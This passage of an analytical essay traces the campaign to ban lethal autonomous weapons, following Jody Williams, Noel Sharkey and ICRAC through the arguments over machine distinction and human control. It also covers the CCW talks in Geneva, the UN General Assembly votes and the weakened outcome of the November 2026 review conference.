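The front-line case fits Sassòli's advice to limit such weapons, for now, to intense fighting against declared hostile forces. The calculation assumes fixed error rates, but an enemy who games the system would try to change them. It also leaves out how often soldiers in the same city would make the same mistake, which is what Arkin wanted to know.

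A technical objection can therefore weaken as machines improve, but someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill will object just as much at 9 per cent as at 91. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website from about 2012, applied this point to the campaign. Its writer, who had presented the first version of the Berlin statement, noted that people also fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that a robot that recognises armed people might kill fewer people than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. The writer concluded that if the machines' limits were the main worry, the remedy would be regulation and slow deployment, and that a ban needed a principle of its own.

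If machines ever make fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers, upholding the principle will mean accepting some deaths that the machines would have prevented. In the Georgetown essay, Williams says that opponents of a ban expect better technology to make the objections obsolete, and she calls this argument diversionary. But it is a fair response to objections about what machines can recognise.

### What changed after 2012

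The forecasts shortened quickly. Goose told Democracy Now! that most roboticists expected fully autonomous weapons to take at least 10 and maybe 20 or 30 years, though some thought cruder versions were only a few years away. The 2015 open letter's forecast included the qualification "practically if not legally", quoted in Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. Williams dropped that qualification in VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, where she wrote that the experts had said such weapons *will* be on the battlefield within years. By April 2016 she told Mitra that they were "essentially real", citing a South Korean border sentry that could become autonomous at the flick of a switch.

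The ICRC (2026) says in an August advocacy paper that the question is no longer whether anyone will use autonomous weapons. This weakens one of Williams's arguments in VICE, that no army could claim to need weapons that no army had fielded. She had also predicted that fielding them would create the need. Beldon's 2022 introduction reads like an example of this, because he warned that Britain would invite disaster if it did not consider autonomy.

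These forecasts concern when armies could field the weapons, not when the weapons could obey the law. Sharkey was too pessimistic about machine recognition, since current vision models can readily tell an ice cream from a rifle in a clear picture. The comparison with a knitting pattern is also outdated, because modern systems learn from examples and don't require a written definition of a civilian.

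The harder part of distinction is determining a person's legal status, which a picture may not reveal. A man with a rifle may be guarding his sheep, and a fighter may be trying to surrender. The ICRC warned in a March 2026 paper that people's status, and the protection they are entitled to, can change rapidly before a strike. Sharkey's worry about deception also remains current. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to failure when opponents deceive it or tamper with it.

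Peter Asaro made ICRAC's updated technical case at an informal meeting of the UN General Assembly's First Committee on 13 May 2025. He said that good, up-to-date training data is hard to get in a war zone, and that each substantial update to a system may break something and require new testing. Generative AI also produces false output that is hard to tell from accurate results. He gave no error rates for machines or for soldiers, so he did not settle the comparison Arkin had asked for.

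Many autonomous weapons already in service avoid the problem of recognising civilians. The ICRC notes that warships' missile defences generally work in controlled surroundings against clearly military objects. It also observes that armies want to loosen those limits and that autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to build.

Asaro also worried about systems that list targets faster than people can check them. These systems belong at level 2 of Sharkey's scale, where a person still chooses the target, and Sharkey had accepted that level only if the person could consider the choice properly. A weapon can therefore fall outside the campaign's definition of a killer robot and still leave the person too little time to consider the choice, as Sharkey feared.

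### The return to human dignity

On the same day, Asaro gave a second ICRAC statement, about ethics. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) said that even if autonomous weapons were highly accurate, accuracy would not be enough. He argued that proportionality involves the value of a life, a home or a military objective, and that these values are not numbers. Any numbers a programmer assigns to them are therefore arbitrary, and a developer who lets an algorithm learn them from data gives up responsibility for them. In his view, only a moral agent who understands the value of a life may decide to end it.

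Asaro then distinguished between targeting a tank, whose crew may die, and targeting people directly. In war, he argued, force is supposed to remove a threat, and killing is only a means to that end. When a machine is designed to find and kill people, killing becomes the goal, and the designers have in effect authorised the deaths in advance. He would accept autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and installations, if they were carefully regulated and supervised by humans.

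The crew of the tank might not see much difference. A defender of the weapons would also dispute his claim that any life an algorithm takes is "by definition, taken arbitrarily", since a commander chose to send the machine. But the argument does not depend on how good machine vision is. By then ICRAC, the experts' own group, was basing much of its case on the moral argument Williams had started with.

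The Red Cross draws a similar line. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the Red Cross wanted to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operators cannot adequately predict and those that target people. Its representative, Gisel, defended both bans by citing the risk of violating humanitarian law, which is closer to Sharkey's reasoning than to Williams's. In a post on the Red Cross's law blog the same month, *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) set aside accuracy and reliability and wrote that deciding who dies requires a conscience.

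On 3 December 2026 the blog carried another article, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for states to return urgently to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Williams began with the premise in its title, but the proposed ban would cover only weapons that target people.

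## Williams and the experts at the United Nations talks in Geneva

Williams and the roboticists put their case to governments mainly in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the convention in 1980 as a framework for protocols on particular weapons, and by 2014 it had five. The 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, which no army had yet fielded. The campaign wanted a sixth protocol that would do the same for autonomous weapons.

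### Who speaks and who decides

According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First UN meeting on killer robots*, the first meetings on autonomous weapons were open to all governments, including those that had not joined the convention, and to UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered non-governmental organisations. Invited experts opened each session with short presentations and then took questions from delegates. The campaign had its own nameplate, and its members could make statements, question the experts, hand out papers and hold lunchtime events in the building. Sharkey could therefore speak from the podium and Williams from the floor, but neither had any part in the decisions.

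Only states make decisions at the talks, and they do so by consensus. They needed consensus to start the talks and to continue them each year, and they would need it again to open negotiations on a treaty, so a single objection could stop the process at any stage. A government that dislikes a treaty can therefore hold out until the others accept weaker wording, without having to persuade them.

The early meetings produced no commitments. The chair wrote the report on his own responsibility, and the delegates did not have to endorse it.

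### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Governments first debated killer robots together in another UN body, the Human Rights Council. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a law professor at Pretoria and then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Council. He asked every country for an immediate moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots" until there was an international framework for them, and he wanted a high-level panel to propose one within a year.

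Twenty governments responded in the debate. Several, including the United States, Britain, France, Brazil and Pakistan, wanted the CCW to take up the subject (Wareham 2014, *Report on Activities*). France, which was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, prepared a proposal. On 15 November 2013 the member states agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May.

Wareham told Collective 20 that the Americans allowed the talks and put them in the CCW "because they thought they could control it". She offered no evidence about American intentions, and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, had also asked for the talks to be held there. The campaign saw an advantage in the CCW too, because its members include all five permanent members of the Security Council and the main developers of the weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2014) pointed out. These countries would therefore help to write any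 rules, but each had a veto and could also decline to join the result.

Heyns told the first CCW meeting on killer robots that it was "equally important" to pursue the matter in human rights bodies, since human rights law applies at all times and not only in war.

### May 2014

The campaign sent 40 people to the first meeting, which ran from 13 to 16 May. Sharkey came as chair of ICRAC, which had ten people on the delegation list, and Williams was the only delegate of the Nobel Women's Initiative. The campaign had planned for Sharkey, Williams and Goose to brief reporters together on 12 May. Wareham confirmed in her report that a briefing took place and that Williams released the laureates' statement, but did not mention Sharkey in connection with the briefing.

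Both were certainly in the room on the afternoon of 13 May. Sharkey had been invited as an expert to debate Arkin. Much of what the two men said repeated their exchange at the Red Cross in March, but Sharkey also attacked Arkin's assumption that a single country would use the weapons in limited circumstances. He expected large-scale investment and mass proliferation, and argued that nobody could know what would happen when different countries' devices met.

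When the chair invited questions, nobody spoke for a while. Then Williams asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She added that letting robots make life-and-death decisions was not inevitable, even if the robots themselves might be.

This is the best record of Williams and Sharkey at work in the same session, although nothing shows that they planned it. Sharkey had disputed what the machines could do, and Williams questioned why anyone would build them. Her question was a fair one to ask in front of the governments that would be buying the weapons, but it doesn't refute Arkin, since a weapon might spare civilians even if its makers built it for other reasons. Delegates from China and Sierra Leone then pressed Arkin as well, the Chinese delegate in a personal capacity.

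Asaro, the other ICRAC member among the invited experts, spoke in the ethics session on 14 May. He argued that the Geneva Conventions have human judgement built into them and called for a norm of meaningful human control over every use of violent force. Other ICRAC members spoke from the floor. Sassòli had said that one advantage of robots was that they would not commit rape. Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, replied that rape is often state policy. Williams could have given the same answer to Tom Standage, who made a similar point on television in 2012.

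ICRAC also disagreed with Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor who placed responsibility at the moment someone launches the attack. ICRAC's speaker objected that this treats the launch as the final human decision, when the point of an autonomous weapon is to leave later decisions to the machine.

Williams and the roboticists spoke on different days at the campaign's lunchtime events. The programme from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) lists Sharkey, Roff and Altmann on technical and operational concerns on the 14th, and Asaro on ethics on the 15th. It lists Williams on the last day, in a panel called "The Way Forward" with Goose and Jayantha Dhanapala, the president of Pugwash and a former UN disarmament chief. Pugwash's *Geneva killer robot side event* (2014) confirms that this panel took place.

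Williams also complained that all 18 invited experts were men. Norway's delegation made the same complaint. In an article for *Foreign Policy*, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted, Williams wrote that men in the campaign had heard privately that there were "no suitable women to fill the slots". Half of the campaign's own delegation were women, including Docherty and Roff.

Two days after the meeting, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that his group had fulfilled the first part of its founding statement. This was accurate, since the founders had called for an international discussion and 87 countries had now held one. But Sharkey quoted only two of the original proposals, on the threshold of armed conflict and on prohibiting armed autonomous systems. The founders had also wanted governments to discuss remotely operated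 machines, and the British and American delegations made clear that these talks were not about those. Sharkey wrote that "this is what ICRAC was calling for", but not that ICRAC had brought the meeting about.

### What counts as human control

Five states called for a ban in May 2014: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. Many more supported "meaningful human control" over targeting and attacks, which Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) describes as the main common ground. Article 36 had suggested the principle, and the campaign made it a central message.

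The campaign maintained that banning the weapons and requiring human control were the same demand. After the second meeting, Wareham (2015) explained in *Report on Activities* that a ban sets out what states must not do and a requirement of human control sets out what they must do, "but the result is the same". That is true only if everyone means the same thing by control. Pakistan had already warned in 2014 that it would not accept the "vague" notion of human control as a substitute for a prohibition. In 2015 Israel told the meeting that human judgement would be part of developing, testing, approving and deploying such weapons in any case, because people design the machines and decide to use them. On that reading, a country could promise human control and still field a weapon that picks its own targets.

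ICRAC's experts tried to close this gap. At the April 2015 meeting, they argued from the floor that meaningful human control was meant to be a moral and legal standard, not a technical one, and asked how states could achieve it. They also asked how anyone would inspect the software, and whether the talks could cover uses outside war before those uses became loopholes. Roff was now an invited expert.

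Another invited speaker, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, was more optimistic than most diplomats. He called the definition of autonomy "straight-forward" and thought it should be possible to tell from a weapon's software or hardware whether it allows meaningful human control. When ICRAC asked him where AI researchers stood, he said they were in the process of taking a position and that silence would put their reputation at risk. The large open letter came out that July.

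Sharkey addressed the problem in most detail in April 2018, after states had replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. He told the group on 10 April that he was speaking as chair of "an academic NGO". The next day he delivered ICRAC's statement on human control and said he was pleased that states were beginning to consider policies on it. "Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems", a working paper he wrote for the session, pointed governments to the extensive scientific and engineering research on how people supervise machines.

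This research matters because a person can be formally in charge and still have no real control, which was the point of Sharkey's five levels. A commander who had only approved the weapon's settings beforehand would fall far short of his standard. Guidelines like his would have defined "meaningful" clearly enough for governments to test a weapon against it. That may be one reason the states developing such weapons preferred looser wording, such as the United States' "appropriate levels of human judgment".

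### Fewer shared appearances after 2014

Williams and Sharkey were both involved in the April 2015 meeting, but no record shows them on a platform together. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' delegation list (2015) has Sharkey, Asaro and Altmann under ICRAC. Williams spoke at the campaign's opening event on 13 April with Nash, Docherty and Wareham, and the flyer, *Time for Swift Action* (2015), lists nobody from ICRAC. *Second multilateral meeting opens* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015) reports that she told the audience that whether to build the weapons "is a decision that we as human beings can make". She also wrote the lead article for one issue of the daily bulletin that campaigners gave delegates.

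One small sign of closer contact is an ICRAC podcast recording named "JodyWilliams", listed among the media links in Wareham's 2015 report. ICRAC evidently interviewed or recorded her that spring, but the file name does not identify the interviewer.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016) lists another AI professor, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, under the campaign's own name for the April 2016 meeting. Williams and Sharkey were billed together in Geneva in November 2017, but this doesn't prove that both attended.

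### Williams's case for leaving

By the time she wrote her Georgetown essay, Williams had given up on the CCW. States developing autonomous weapons, among which she named the United States, Israel, South Korea, Russia and China, argued that a ban was premature and that it was impossible to prohibit weapons nobody could define. She thought these arguments had helped to stall the talks, but she blamed the consensus rule more. Because one opponent could stop negotiations before they started, she thought talks run by consensus would "never" deal with the weapons in any meaningful way. Unless the CCW changed course dramatically, she predicted, willing states would negotiate a treaty outside the UN. In the meantime, they could declare moratoriums or pass national bans.

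This was plausible because she had already seen willing governments leave the CCW and ban landmines. Wareham, who had been through the same negotiations, told Collective 20 that "you can negotiate a treaty wherever you want", and mentioned a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if the five countries on Williams's list stayed out, it would mostly bind governments that had no plans to build autonomous weapons. Supporters can answer that a ban may change what outsiders do by making a weapon disreputable. Wareham says that the number of landmine victims has fallen steadily since 1997, although the major powers never joined the landmine treaty. The comparison is limited because many landmine victims lived in countries that could join the treaty and clear their fields, whereas a few advanced militaries lead the development of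 autonomous weapons and regard them as important to their future.

Williams's "never" is also too strong as a statement about the rule itself, since the same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers. But no major power had much to lose by giving up blinding lasers, and at the 2014 meeting the Czech delegate said of autonomous weapons, "This is nothing like blinding lasers."

### The votes in New York

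States could get around the veto without leaving the UN by going to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of states and others.

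A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. This time Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution set up informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which covered ethics and human rights in more depth than the Geneva talks had. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups that published these figures, wants states to negotiate in the Assembly or another forum where a few governments cannot block progress. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

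States that voted yes supported addressing the subject but did not necessarily accept a ban. The campaign's demand had also changed. According to CIVICUS, it now sought a ban on systems that target people, lack meaningful human control or have effects nobody can adequately predict, with strict rules for the rest. More than 120 states supported this two-part approach.

### November 2026

Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last good chance to meet it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority supported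 the plan.

Negotiators then weakened the text behind closed doors. By Thursday evening someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term apparently nobody could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone from the draft.

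The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, and any of them can still block the result. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. His account of the final night is mostly about Russia, though, and some of it comes from talk in the corridors.

According to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to just talk "for the 14th year". Løvold concluded that governments serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, as Williams had argued years before.

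### How much Williams and the experts changed

The campaign's best claim to influence is that it helped start the talks. The CCW took up the subject a year after "Losing Humanity" and seven months after the London launch, which is very fast for disarmament diplomacy. Switzerland called the campaign a "crucial precursor" to the 2014 meeting. UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014) records that Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN in Geneva, acknowledged the leadership of Williams and Dhanapala by name in his opening speech. He did not single out Sharkey in that passage, but the invitations to Sharkey and Asaro show that the organisers took ICRAC's expertise seriously.

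Other people did as much to get the talks started. Heyns gave governments their first occasion to debate the subject, and France found the wording that everyone could accept. Agreeing was also easy, because the states had promised only to talk for four days. If Wareham is right that Washington expected to control the process, American consent doesn't show that anyone had persuaded Washington of anything. Most of the praise for the campaign comes from closing speeches that Wareham, its coordinator, wrote down herself.

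The clearest change that followed something Williams said in Geneva was the inclusion of women among the speakers. None of the 18 experts in 2014 were women, but ten of the 30 presenters in 2015 were. Even on this issue she had allies, since Norway had also complained and Article 36 had collected pledges from men to refuse places on all-male panels.

Williams and Sharkey are harder to connect with what happened after 2022. By then Guterres and Pope Leo XIV were pressing governments, and armies were using AI in Ukraine and Gaza. In November 2026, the AP and Løvold mostly quoted other campaigners. But the lack of a treaty is poor evidence that the pair's arguments failed, because most governments at the conference already wanted negotiations and Russia could still block them.
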